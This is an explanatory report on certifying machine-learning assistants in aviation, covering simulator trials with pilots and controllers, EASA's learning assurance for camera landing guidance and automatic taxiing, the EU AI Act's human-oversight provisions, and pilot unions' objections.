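A follow-up study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon and comment aloud. The display showed which other aircraft each program was taking into account. The controllers saw that Hawk was treating a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a problem, although it was only 12 knots faster. At that rate it gains one nautical mile every five minutes, which a controller would hardly consider a problem.

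The explanation was useful here because it exposed a mistake. A display like this could lower controllers' trust in one decision while improving their judgement of the system. However, the controllers were watching rather than handling their own traffic, so they had time for such reasoning.

### What small trials can establish

Small simulator trials are a cheap way to find faults, such as a red box that won't go away, before anyone builds them into an aircraft. One pilot is enough to reveal a fault like that, but small trials are much worse at showing that an assistant is safe. If 12 pilots try an assistant and none of them follows a piece of bad advice, the true share of pilots who would follow it could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With five pilots, it could be as high as 45 per cent.

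Volunteers know that something is about to happen. The FOCUS pilots' startle ratings for the lightning strike averaged 7.0 out of 10, but with a standard deviation of 3.1, so some were much less startled than others. Pilots who volunteer to test an assistant may also be more interested in the technology and more patient with it than their colleagues.

Short exposure is probably the most serious limitation of these trials, because nobody becomes complacent about a system after 20 minutes of training and two flights. Kirwan suggests simulations that last months instead of days or weeks. These would be expensive, but more short trials can't replace them.

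### From prototypes to requirements

Kirwan drew his requirements for AI teammates mostly from earlier research, and the prototypes served to test them. He started with EASA's AI levels, reviewed some 70 years of human factors research, including Bainbridge's, and turned its lessons into questions that a design team can answer with evidence. He reports 165 questions, although his listed counts add up to 167. EASA's guidance covers 51 of the questions.

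| Area | Number | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Pilots or controllers taking part in the search for hazards |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Whether the person can reject a task |
| Sense-making | 44 | Whether the user can see data the AI ignored |
| Communication | 21 | Avoiding any imitation of human emotions |
| Teamworking | 11 | Enough skilled people to recover if the AI fails |
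| Errors and failure management | 13 | Examples of wrong AI advice in training |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills that users will need |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

Between December 2023 and January 2025, the design teams went through the questions, usually taking a full day for each assistant. They answered each question with yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, and gave reasons. For FOCUS, this raised 27 issues, such as how to show whether the assistant is on and whether its prompts might interfere with other alarms. The review also used comments from pilots in the first trial, who had found the red too strong and asked for a voice.

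The question about imitating emotions is relevant to FOCUS. When the assistant started, an icon of two people supporting each other appeared for half a second, partly to make the system seem more human. One pilot said the icon disturbed his scan of the instruments but also helped him to take a step back. Kirwan cites research from outside aviation in which people cared about an AI teammate's performance and not its identity, and teams did better when they knew the teammate was an AI. He concludes that aviation probably doesn't need personified assistants.

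Most questions in the last two areas could not be answered for prototypes, but some could stop a finished product. Kirwan writes that after an accident, a court may ask a pilot or controller who followed bad advice why they failed to recognise it, and one who rejected good advice why they ignored it. He thinks this could lead unions to oppose such systems.

Design teams have an interest in answering yes to questions about their own assistants, and some of the answers rest on weak evidence. One answer was that users trust the AI without over-trusting it, because the pilots and controllers knew they were using prototypes. That reason will no longer apply once the product enters service. According to the same entry, nobody had taught the pilots and controllers to recognise when the AI was malfunctioning.

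The teams also said that people can detect the AI's errors. Pilots did notice them, but most came from mistakes in the database, which might hold a wrong fact about an airport, for example. Kirwan expects developers to have removed nearly all of these before service. The remaining errors would then be the hardest to spot, and pilots would have had less practice at catching any. Two of his requirements address this problem. Users should see the AI give wrong advice during simulator training, and they should have enough displays of critical functions that bypass the AI to check the true state of the aircraft themselves.

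## Camera-based landing guidance and automatic taxiing: the proof EASA asks for

Simulator trials can test how pilots work with an assistant, but a manufacturer also has to prove that the machine will give the right answer in weather or at airports its developers never tried, which those trials can't establish. In Issue 02 of the concept paper, EASA applied its objectives to two systems from industry research. One guides a small aircraft to a runway by camera, and the other taxis an airliner between gate and runway. EASA covered nearly every kind of evidence it expects for the landing system, but it only described the taxiing system and chose its AI level.

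### A camera that finds the runway

Daedalean, a company in Zurich, developed its visual landing system for small private aircraft, which often use airfields without the radio beams that guide airliners. The system uses a forward-looking camera and works by day, in good visibility, on hard-surface runways. In two reports with EASA, Daedalean examined how to adapt conventional software assurance to machine learning. The FAA published a report in 2022, after a joint project that included flight tests.

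Conventional software prepares the camera image, and a neural network finds the runway in it. The software then crops the image to the runway, and the network locates the runway's four corners. The software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths these positions over time, and displays how far the aircraft is from the chosen approach path, sideways and vertically. The display is similar to what an instrument landing system would show the pilot at a larger airport.

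The pilot chooses the runway, flies the aircraft and decides whether to land, so EASA classifies the system as Level 1A. However, EASA's list of functions also includes a signal for when the pilot should abandon the landing. Advice on going around belongs at Level 1B, so a developer who kept this signal would have to accept the higher level or argue that the signal only reports a fault.

The pilot can often see when the network makes a mistake, because the display shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners marked where the network placed them. EASA reasons that the guidance will be accurate if the corners are in the right place, and a pilot can judge that at a glance without understanding neural networks. The picture doesn't show errors in the later calculation, but engineers wrote that part and can test it in the usual way. It may not show a wrong choice of runway either, because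 the corners will look correct even if the network has marked the left-hand runway of a parallel pair and the controller has cleared the aircraft for the right-hand one.

The system also estimates its own uncertainty and switches off its guidance when that estimate is high or when an image differs too much from the training data. On a clear day the pilot can then land by eye, so losing the guidance is far less dangerous than losing the autopilot was on Air France flight 447.

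### An airliner that taxis itself

EASA illustrates Boeing's experimental taxiing system with an airliner landing at Seattle-Tacoma. The system monitors the radio for messages addressed to the flight, interprets the controller's clearance, reads it back and plans a route to the gate. The pilots check the route on a display and activate the system, which then operates the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detects obstacles, and the system stops, follows them or goes around them. At marked holding points, such as the one before a runway crossing, it stops unless the controller has cleared it to continue.

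The pilot who would normally steer monitors the system instead. The crew can change the route, override the system or disconnect it at any time. They also have to check that the airport map is current and that conditions suit automatic taxiing. The expected benefits are a lower crew workload and fewer step-by-step directions from ground control. The drawback is that Bainbridge thought people were bad at monitoring.

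The taxiing system is harder to classify than the landing system. It drives the aircraft, so it is above Level 1, and its designers fixed the division of tasks in advance, which points to Level 2A. But it reads the clearance back to the controller without the crew's approval, so it has a little authority of its own, as a Level 2B system does. The use case classifies it as 2A on the grounds that a system belongs at the level it resembles most, even if it has a few features of a higher level. Under EASA's rule for cases of doubt, the system would be 2B, and its maker would face more demanding objectives for teamwork.

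Controllers rely on the readback to catch misunderstandings. If the system has misheard the name of a taxiway, the controller can notice and correct the mistake. If it reads back the right name but plans the wrong route, only the pilots can notice, when they check the display. After that check, they depend on the view outside and on the cockpit controls. Boeing wants the pilots' controls to move with the automation's commands, so that the crew can see and feel the steering.

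The faster an aircraft taxis, the harder it is for the pilot to stop in time for an obstacle the lidar has missed. At 30 knots, the normal maximum for taxiing in the use case, an aircraft covers about 15 metres per second. If the pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes fairly firmly, the aircraft needs roughly 105 metres to stop. At 10 knots, the maximum in turns, it needs about 22 metres. A manufacturer that relies on the pilot to catch missed obstacles may therefore have to limit the taxi speed.

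Boeing looked for hazards using System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts draw the operation as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Here, these include air traffic control, the pilots, the airline staff who load the maps, and the automation. The analysts then ask when each command would be unsafe. The method suits accidents like Überlingen, where instructions could conflict without any equipment breaking. It could also identify a case where an airline loads last month's map and the system accurately follows its route onto a closed taxiway.

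### Why line-by-line tracing fails

Developers of aircraft software have to link every requirement to the code that meets it and to a test that confirms it. They also have to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, because code without one may do something unexpected. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability as part of the foundation of aviation software certification.

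A neural network can pass such a check without anyone learning whether it finds runways. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and engineers can trace it to a short requirement. Whether it finds the runway depends on the network's weights, the numbers set during training. There may be millions of them, and engineers can't trace any single weight to a requirement.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is working on this problem. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the committee wrote that the machine develops the detailed design during training and that engineers cannot trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call the existing standards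 for aircraft systems, software and aeronautical data insufficient for the same reason.

EASA's substitute is learning assurance. The developer states exactly which conditions the model has to work in, shows that the data cover them, and tests the model on unseen data. These conditions take the place of the individual requirements in ordinary software. According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 describes them as a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is weaker than traceability because learning assurance can only establish that the model answers well enough, often enough, under those conditions.

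### The conditions and the data

EASA describes the operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain applies to the whole system, and for the landing system it includes altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The operational design domain applies to the machine-learning part. It is more detailed and also includes the brightness and contrast of the image the network receives.

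Werner and colleagues warn that the car industry uses "operational design domain" for what EASA calls the operational domain, so an engineer who changes industries can easily misread a document. They note that EASA sets objectives for descriptions of operating conditions but does not say which tools or methods to use. Their method, which they tried on a collision-avoidance program, describes the conditions in tables and derives the more detailed set from the broader one.

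Developers can also avoid most of the uncertainty in collision avoidance. ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend as TCAS does, looks up its advice in a precalculated table that is too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. A neural network can compress the table but introduces errors. A hybrid design called a Safety Net keeps much of the memory saving while ensuring that the compressed data are correct. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) matches this design with EASA's objectives and argues that it can simplify certification. The design works because the table is finite, so developers can check every entry against a correct answer. They cannot do the same for camera-based landing guidance because nobody has a complete table of everything a runway can look like.

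For the landing system, the developers therefore have to rely on good data. People marked the four corners of the runway in every image, and reviewers checked samples of the labels using a standard method for inspecting batches of goods. Several people worked independently so that one person's habits would not distort all the labels. The developers collected the data with the same kind of camera used in operation and recorded every change to an image so that anyone could reproduce it.

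The developers then divided the images into training, validation and test sets. The network learns from the training set, the developers use the validation set to compare versions of the network, and they keep the test set for the end. They made sure the validation and test sets included runways that weren't in the training set, because a network could otherwise do well by remembering a particular hangar beside a particular runway. A separate group prepared the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase, so the developers could not tune the network to it.

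### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V. They write requirements on the way down, produce the code at the bottom, and test it against the requirements on the way up. EASA expects applicants to add a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, the team collects data, trains the model and tests it. In the second, it transfers the trained model to the aircraft computer that will run it and tests the model again.

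The second round of tests matters because the transfer can change the model. Developers often train on powerful computers and then round the network's numbers or remove some of its connections so that it runs on smaller hardware. A network that found every corner during training may place them slightly differently afterwards. Daedalean's strategy was to do most of the testing on the final version, so that it had to prove little about the tools used for training.

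Before the team finishes, it rechecks whether the stated conditions and the three data sets were appropriate. If test flights show that low sun matters more than expected, the team has to add it to the conditions and collect more images.

EASA did not intend the use case to be complete. The two research reports behind it did not set out full requirements, which EASA says would be a central part of a real assessment. The FAA project also ran short of time and flew the system on uncertified commercial hardware. An applicant would need both full requirements and certified hardware.

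### Tests on runways the network has never seen

EASA wants evidence that a model generalises, meaning that it performs about as well on new data as on the data it learned from. The developers measured two kinds of error: missing a runway, which leaves the pilot with an empty display, and detecting one where there is none, which may guide the pilot to a taxiway. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so they have to decide which is worse. The developers also trained the network several times on slightly different data. Similar results each time suggest that its success does not depend on a few images.

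A worked example shows roughly how much such tests can prove. Suppose a developer films 20 approaches to each of 100 runways and keeps 15 of the runways for the final test. The test set then contains 300 approaches, or 180,000 images at five images per second and two minutes per approach. Suppose also that the guidance is good enough on all 300 approaches.

Successive images are almost identical, so the developer has something closer to 300 pieces of evidence than to 180,000. With no failures in 300 independent approaches, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. If failures depend mainly on the runway, for example because unusual markings confuse the network, the developer has in effect tested only 15 cases, and up to 18 per cent of all runways could cause trouble.

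Suppose also that the authorities accept at most one hazardous failure per 100,000 approaches, a fairly mild target. The developer would need about 300,000 faultless approaches to show this by testing alone. For a target of one in 10 million, it would need 30 million.

Nobody will fly 300,000 test approaches, so the developer has to combine testing with other arguments. Some are theoretical. A network with many adjustable numbers needs more data before its test results can be trusted, and mathematicians can use this relationship to calculate limits on the error, though for large networks the limits are often too loose to help. Other arguments concern the rest of the system. The conventional software that smooths the positions can keep a few bad images from pulling the guidance off course, and the developers calculated how far an error in the corners would shift the aircraft's estimated position.

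Robustness means that the model still works under difficult conditions. For the landing system, EASA refers to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result and can show that a network relies on a nearby building, much as the wolf classifier in Roadmap 1.0 relied on snow. Because a saliency map only explains a result after the fact, a developer would also have to test the network with rain on the lens, a worn threshold marking or a vehicle parked across one corner to prove robustness.

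#### Monitoring in service

Some failures will only appear after approval. EASA suggests that the landing system record its inputs so that the developer can check whether aircraft fly in the conditions assumed during development. The system can also compare the camera's guidance with satellite positioning and, where available, the radio landing system. If storage is limited, it can save only the cases with a large disagreement or high uncertainty. This could miss errors that the other sensors share and for which the system reports low uncertainty, so it would be useful to also save a random sample of ordinary approaches.

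The developer also has to detect slow changes. Airports repaint markings and replace lamps, so a model that was good enough in its first year may perform worse in its fifth. In September 2026, EASA advised aviation authorities to ask applicants how they would detect such drift. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model, but that requires new evidence. EASA expects to need new guidance on which changes to a learned model count as major and which data belong to the approved design.

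### Assurance levels and the ceiling for machine learning

How much of this evidence an applicant must provide depends on the assurance level. For aircraft equipment, the levels run from A to E. On a large aeroplane, level A applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B to hazardous failures, C to major ones, D to minor ones, and E to failures with no effect on safety. Developers of air traffic systems use a similar scale. For the camera guidance, EASA considered failures up to hazardous. Connecting the system to an autopilot could make these failures more severe and would also raise the system's AI level.

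The concept paper at first excluded machine learning from the most critical levels. SAE International and EUROCAE also limit the first issue of their draft standard to level C for aircraft and to the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. Applicants still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the result is higher than C. EASA grades a failure of camera guidance as hazardous, which calls for level B on a large aeroplane, so the standard would not cover it there. On the smallest aeroplanes, the same severity can lead to a lower level.

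Such a ceiling is sensible while regulators have little experience with learned models, but it rules out systems that could prevent accidents. Certifiers have traditionally assessed what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* recounts that EASA's Proposed Issue 03 offers a "net safety benefit" credit, which may lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes the operation safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The credit isn't available where failure would be catastrophic, and the level can't go below a fixed minimum.

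Whether the credit improves safety depends on how well the applicant can estimate the benefit. Suppose 10 in a million approaches by small aircraft end in an accident, and camera guidance would prevent 3 of these and cause 1. Approval would then prevent a net 2 accidents per million approaches. But lower assurance also leaves more errors undetected, and if the system caused 3 accidents instead of 1, the benefit would be gone. An applicant would therefore have to show that there is still a net benefit despite the lower assurance, and the best evidence for that comes from service, which begins only after approval.

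EASA's draft offers a partial answer, "shadow operations", in which a system runs and records its results while nobody relies on them. These can show how often the guidance would have been wrong, but not how many accidents pilots would have avoided, because the pilots never saw the guidance.

Proposed Issue 03 also covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In Issue 02, EASA included them in its map of AI techniques but did not yet apply its guidance to them. According to the same essay, the draft allows developers to use ready-made models after careful evaluation of their performance, with strict limits on how critical the function may be.

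A ready-made language model undermines most of learning assurance. The applicant didn't choose the training data, often can't inspect them, and can't show that they cover the intended conditions. The applicant must then rely on testing, and the worked example shows that a few hundred tests prove little. The limit on criticality is therefore the most important safeguard. A function with a narrow vocabulary would be easier to defend. For example, if a developer used a ready-made model to interpret taxi clearances, the system could reject any instruction that didn't match a taxiway on the map, and the pilots would still check the route.

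### What a watching pilot can make up for

The landing example can also include the pilot. Suppose the system's monitor switches off the guidance in 9 out of 10 cases where it is wrong, and the pilot notices 9 out of 10 of the remaining errors. If the network fails in 1 approach in 100, an error goes uncorrected in 1 approach in 10,000. To show that the system and pilot together meet the target of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 3,000 faultless test approaches instead of 300,000, and the pilot accounts for a factor of ten in that reduction.

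That is a large saving, but the developer has to justify it with evidence. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that pilots notice at least 9 errors in 10 would require giving about 30 pilots wrong guidance unexpectedly, and all of them would have to notice. The first trial of the FOCUS assistant had five pilots.

The calculation also assumes that the pilot and the machine make mistakes independently, but low sun behind a runway can dazzle both a camera and a person. If the pilot notices only half of the errors that get past the monitor in such light, uncorrected errors occur in 1 approach in 2,000, five times as often as the developer calculated. Pilots who have seen hundreds of good approaches with the guidance may also check it less carefully than they did in the trial.

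Daedalean's system is close to the best case for relying on a pilot as a check, because it works in clear daylight, when the pilot can compare the guidance with the runway itself. Pilots also need guidance least in those conditions. Guidance would be much more valuable in fog, but the pilot would have nothing to compare it with until shortly before landing. To extend the system to fog, a manufacturer would have to replace the pilot's check with stronger evidence that the system is reliable.

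The pilots' role also affects certification less visibly, through the grading of failures. If a crew is assumed to handle a failure easily, it counts as major instead of hazardous, and the developer works to level C instead of B. This assumption lowers the standard of proof for the machine, perhaps without any test of how a surprised crew responds. MCAS was graded "major" for this reason, so limiting learned systems to level C or below would not have excluded one with the same task.

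EASA's 2026 conference paper proposes a strict test for software tools that manufacturers or airlines use in their own work. A tool may need no approval of its own if people or other means check its outputs fully and independently. If anyone relies on an output without such a check, the tool has to meet a standard that matches the risk. The test is also useful for cockpit equipment, though EASA did not write it for that purpose. A pilot who glances at four corners on a display usefully checks one output. When an aircraft taxis itself, the pilot watching it checks the steering continuously but might not have heard the clearance.

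An applicant can reasonably rely on a pilot in place of some of the evidence about the machine, provided that the pilot has an independent view, enough time and a tested ability to notice the error. The applicant shouldn't count on the pilot for more than roughly one step in reliability of the kind shown here. The joint standard won't settle how far this reliance can go, because the committee left human factors out of its scope. EUROCAE's AI working group page, *WG-114*, lists a separate report on human factors, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

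### Approvals and the joint standard in late 2026

Regulators have so far approved very little machine learning for use on aircraft. Thierry Dubois of Aviation Week predicted in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first approvals would be for systems that warn against running off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

The first came from Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer. Its Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System continuously calculates whether the aircraft can stop on the remaining runway and warns the crew if it can't. In December 2025, the Brazilian regulator, Anac, announced a special condition, a rule for technology that existing requirements don't address. The rule covers neural networks and machine learning, and Anac issued it when it approved Embraer's system (Anac, 2025). EASA then approved the system for the E190-E2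 and E195-E2, and Embraer announced the approval on 17 July 2026 (de Vries, 2026, *EASA Certifies Embraer's Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*).

It is less clear how much of the European approval concerns AI. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions "predictive algorithms", and de Vries describes a calculation based on the aircraft's energy. Neither description implies a learned model. The Brazilian rule strongly suggests that the system contains one, so it is probably the first machine-learning system EASA has approved on an airliner. It would be Level 1 because it only warns the crew.

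Daedalean's traffic detection system, PilotEye, was expected to follow. It uses cameras to find aircraft that don't transmit their position, such as some gliders. AIN (2025) reported in June that Daedalean was aiming for level C and expected approval by the end of the year, and that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits. In October the system was still being certified, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, spoke of a possible approval of an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. That approval does not appear to have come by the autumn. The landing guidance and taxiing systems that EASA used as examples were research projects, not products awaiting approval.

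The joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, has also been delayed. A first vote at SAE in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard's first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Daedalean's network would meet both conditions. Reinforcement learning, which Proposed Issue 03 already covers, has to wait for a report due in June 2027 and a later issue of the standard.

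## The proposed European rules on trustworthy AI in aviation

Regulators approved Embraer's overrun warning as a single product, but EASA is also drafting general rules for machine learning. The main reason is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from a few outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in a product that an outside body must assess before sale. Boeing's taxiing system would probably be high-risk if sold, but Boeing would still answer to aviation authorities because lawmakers kept aviation under its own regulators.

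### How the AI Act reaches aviation

An annex to the Act divides EU product laws into two sections. Manufacturers of medical devices, lifts and other Section A products have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. Aviation is in Section B, along with cars and trains, where most of the Act doesn't apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The position for a high-risk system in an aircraft is now as follows:

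| Articles of the AI Act | Subject | Do they apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| 6(1) | Which AI systems in products are high-risk | Yes |
| 8 to 15 | Requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, transparency and human oversight | No |
| 16 to 27 | Duties of the companies that make, sell and use these systems | No |
| 57 to 59 | Supervised test schemes, known as regulatory sandboxes | Only as far as aviation law has adopted the high-risk requirements |
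| 60a | Testing in real-world conditions | Yes |
| 102 to 112 | Changes to other EU laws, systems already in use, and reviews of the Act | Yes |

The high-risk requirements reach aircraft through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation, the 2018 law on civil aviation under which EASA works. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account. The 2024 text imposed this duty for rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In July 2026 lawmakers extended it to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, which cover crew training, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new paragraphs and notes that lawmakers called them a technical correction. But the extension matters for human oversight, because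 the duty would otherwise have applied to rules on how a manufacturer builds a taxiing system and not to rules on how an airline's crews use it.

"Take into account" is a fairly weak instruction. Lawmakers were much firmer about machinery, which they moved from Section A to Section B at the same time. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk requirements and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the duty covers only the high-risk requirements, and the Act sets no deadline to hold the Commission to if the rules are late. Existing aviation law narrows the difference in coverage by requiring manufacturers to have approved design organisations and airlines to report safety incidents.

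The July amendment also clarified that a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the recitals, a system intended solely for user assistance, convenience or automation has no safety function. A diversion assistant such as COMBI could still qualify even if its manufacturer described it as user assistance, because proposing an airport with too short a runway could endanger the aircraft. The taxiing system would also qualify because its failure could endanger the aircraft, regardless of its manufacturer's description.

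### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Under Article 14, developers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Developers build some of the safeguards into the product and identify others for the organisation that uses it. The article then lists five abilities that the overseer must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Applied to Boeing's taxiing system, they might look like this:

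| What the person must be able to do | During automatic taxiing |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong | Know which obstacles the lidar tends to miss, and see the aircraft drifting off the centreline |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | Keep looking outside after a hundred uneventful trips to the gate |
| Interpret the output correctly | Tell the route the system has planned from the route the controller has cleared |
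| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Steer by hand on an icy taxiway, or reject the planned route |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Brake before a closed taxiway |

The last ability, stopping the system, is hard to apply to aircraft. An airliner can stop safely on most taxiways, but one that stops halfway across a runway may be in the path of a landing aircraft, and an airliner in flight can't stop. When the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected, it did roughly what a stop button does, and the pilots then lost control. A safe state in flight therefore has to include a handover that the crew can manage. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA described a workable human role as including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. Recovery, which the crew of flight 447 needed most, has no direct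 counterpart in Article 14.

Article 14 is also weak on over-reliance, because it only requires the developer to enable people to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely. A pilot may know that attention fades and still miss a wrong turn, just as Mackworth's subjects could not keep up their attention even though they were highly motivated.

The right to override causes a different problem when machines coordinate with each other, as they did at Überlingen. The words "appropriate and proportionate" probably allow EASA to adopt a rule like the one that gives TCAS priority. On the most automated flights, no end user would be present to exercise any of the five abilities.

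### The dates after the 2026 amendment

An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule. The start date for AI in products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An airline that uses AI to select job applicants falls under the Act directly, so the December 2027 date applies to it.

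The delay makes little difference to AI in the cockpit. Lawmakers did not postpone the articles that amend other laws, which have applied since 27 July 2026. The Commission therefore already has to take Article 14 into account when it adopts a rule on AI safety components for aircraft, two years before a lift manufacturer has to comply with it. This duty depends on the Act's definition of a safety component, which also already applies.

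### EASA's proposal of November 2025

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It contains draft "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Detailed specifications are technical standards that EASA issues itself. They aren't binding on their own, but become so when a Commission regulation refers to them or when EASA includes them in the basis for approving a product. EASA presents the draft as its response to the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements.

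The draft covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes EASA's aim of preparing for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming". The specifications are general, so they would apply equally to a cockpit display, a controller's assistant or a tool that grades trainee pilots. As in the concept paper, the evidence required depends on the AI level and the possible harm.

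#### Assurance

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA and several organisations at length on the draft. The draft's requirements on operating conditions and data largely turn the concept paper's learning assurance into specifications. The risk assessment must cover ordinary equipment failures and hazards specific to AI, such as inputs from outside the intended conditions. Once a system is in service, its operator needs measurable performance indicators and records that investigators can use.

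EASA also capped how critical an AI function may be, at least initially, and ruled out learning during operation. If a diversion assistant adjusted itself every night to the airports crews had chosen that day, within a month it would no longer be the system EASA had approved. If crews had favoured an airport for its convenient hotel, the assistant would have learned that preference too. Under the draft, the developer would instead collect the choices, retrain the model on the ground and put the new version through a documented change process. A known error would stay in the aircraft until the update was ready, so crews would need to be told about it in the meantime.

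#### Human factors and ethics

EASA wants users to understand a system's limitations and to be able to intervene safely, and it considers explanations during operation key to both. The draft therefore overlaps with much of Article 14, but it starts from the concept paper's nine objectives on teaming, which are far more specific about what a crew needs from a machine. A disconnect button could satisfy Article 14's wording on override, but the concept paper also requires a Level 2B system to request cross-checks early enough for the pilot to act on them.

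The ethics part deals with bias, fairness and personal data, and some of it also concerns safety. For example, a speech recogniser trained mostly on native English speakers would misunderstand more radio calls from other crews, which is both unfair to them and a safety risk.

In Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, the ethics objective ET-02 covered both over-reliance and users' emotional attachment to a system. Applicants had to ensure that the system carried no risk of either. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation from the month the NPA came out, lists the ethics objectives alongside Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the AI Act. Under the changes it describes, attachment would stay in ethics and over-reliance would move to human factors.

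That is a clear improvement, because no applicant can show that a system carries no risk of over-reliance. People are tempted to stop checking any system that is usually right. Human factors specialists can measure the risk, for example by letting crews use a diversion assistant for weeks, then having it propose an airport whose runway is closed and counting how many crews accept. An authority could set a limit and ask for a redesign if too many did. Article 14 of the AI Act contains no such test, so the aviation rules could end up stricter on this point if EASA demands measurements and not just a description of the training.

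### The pilots' case against machine authority

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots at European level, and the worldwide federation IFALPA published a joint position on 12 December 2025. They accept that AI can strengthen decision-making, data analysis and safety oversight (IFALPA, 2025, abstract). However, they insist that AI must support pilots and never replace them, and that humans must keep full control and accountability. They also ask for explainable systems, calibrated trust, cybersecurity and training that preserves pilots' core skills. They oppose smaller crews partly for the same reasons.

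In Halldale's article, ECA goes further. It wants human operators to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warns against any framework that could be read as giving an AI system even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This is a direct objection to Level 2B, where the machine makes some decisions itself.

The best argument for ECA's position is about accountability. A Level 2B pilot answers for decisions that the machine made, as in the shared descent with Proxima. If the pilot makes every decision, the same person has both authority and accountability. The alternative is to move part of the accountability to the manufacturer, as the FAA's principles do, but EASA hasn't proposed that for Level 2.

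ECA also warns that publishing a category with its own specifications makes it easier for manufacturers to plan such products and for airlines to count on them before anyone has shown that crews can supervise them for years without growing careless. The prototype trials so far have been far too short to show this. ECA adds that a person can anticipate a new situation, whereas a model may stop answering at the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or make up an answer without any warning to the user.

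ECA's case is weaker when it calls for humans to be the sole authority, because today's crews don't have sole authority. An Airbus in its normal mode blocks commands that would stall it, and pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even against a controller's instruction. These restrictions have probably saved many lives. ECA also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and under those standards designers already give programmed systems some authority. The two demands are consistent only if ECA means that no learned system should receive authority until the evidence for it is as good as for a programmed one. That position is hard to dispute, and EASA's cap on criticality partly meets it.

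ECA's rejection of "black box" systems has a similar weakness. It considers a system unsuitable for aircraft if nobody can understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks, even one that only warns of an overrun and leaves the braking to the crew. For such a warning, the rate of missed and false alarms matters more than an explanation of each weight in the network. ECA's demand is much more reasonable for a system that moves the controls, because the crew may have no time to check the result. ECA is also right that calling a system "AI" shouldn't excuse a lower standard of understanding. A manufacturer should have to make up for the limits of learning assurance by providing stronger evidence elsewhere or giving the machine a smaller role.

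#### Who may use the pilots' data

ECA wants airlines and manufacturers to use operational data from pilots only with the pilots' collective consent, and never to use it to punish them. It also asks that manufacturers not pool the data for commercial purposes and that pilots share in any continuing commercial benefit.

The concern is understandable because the FOCUS prototype follows a pilot's gaze and the CODA prototype reads a controller's brain activity. The AI Act offers limited help. Its ban on AI that infers emotions at work has an exception for safety, and its recitals exclude systems that detect fatigue in pilots to prevent accidents from the definition of emotion recognition. The ban would therefore not cover a fatigue monitor, and the dispute would be about what the airline does with the recordings. Pilots who expect a reprimand for landing while tired would have reason to evade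 the monitoring.

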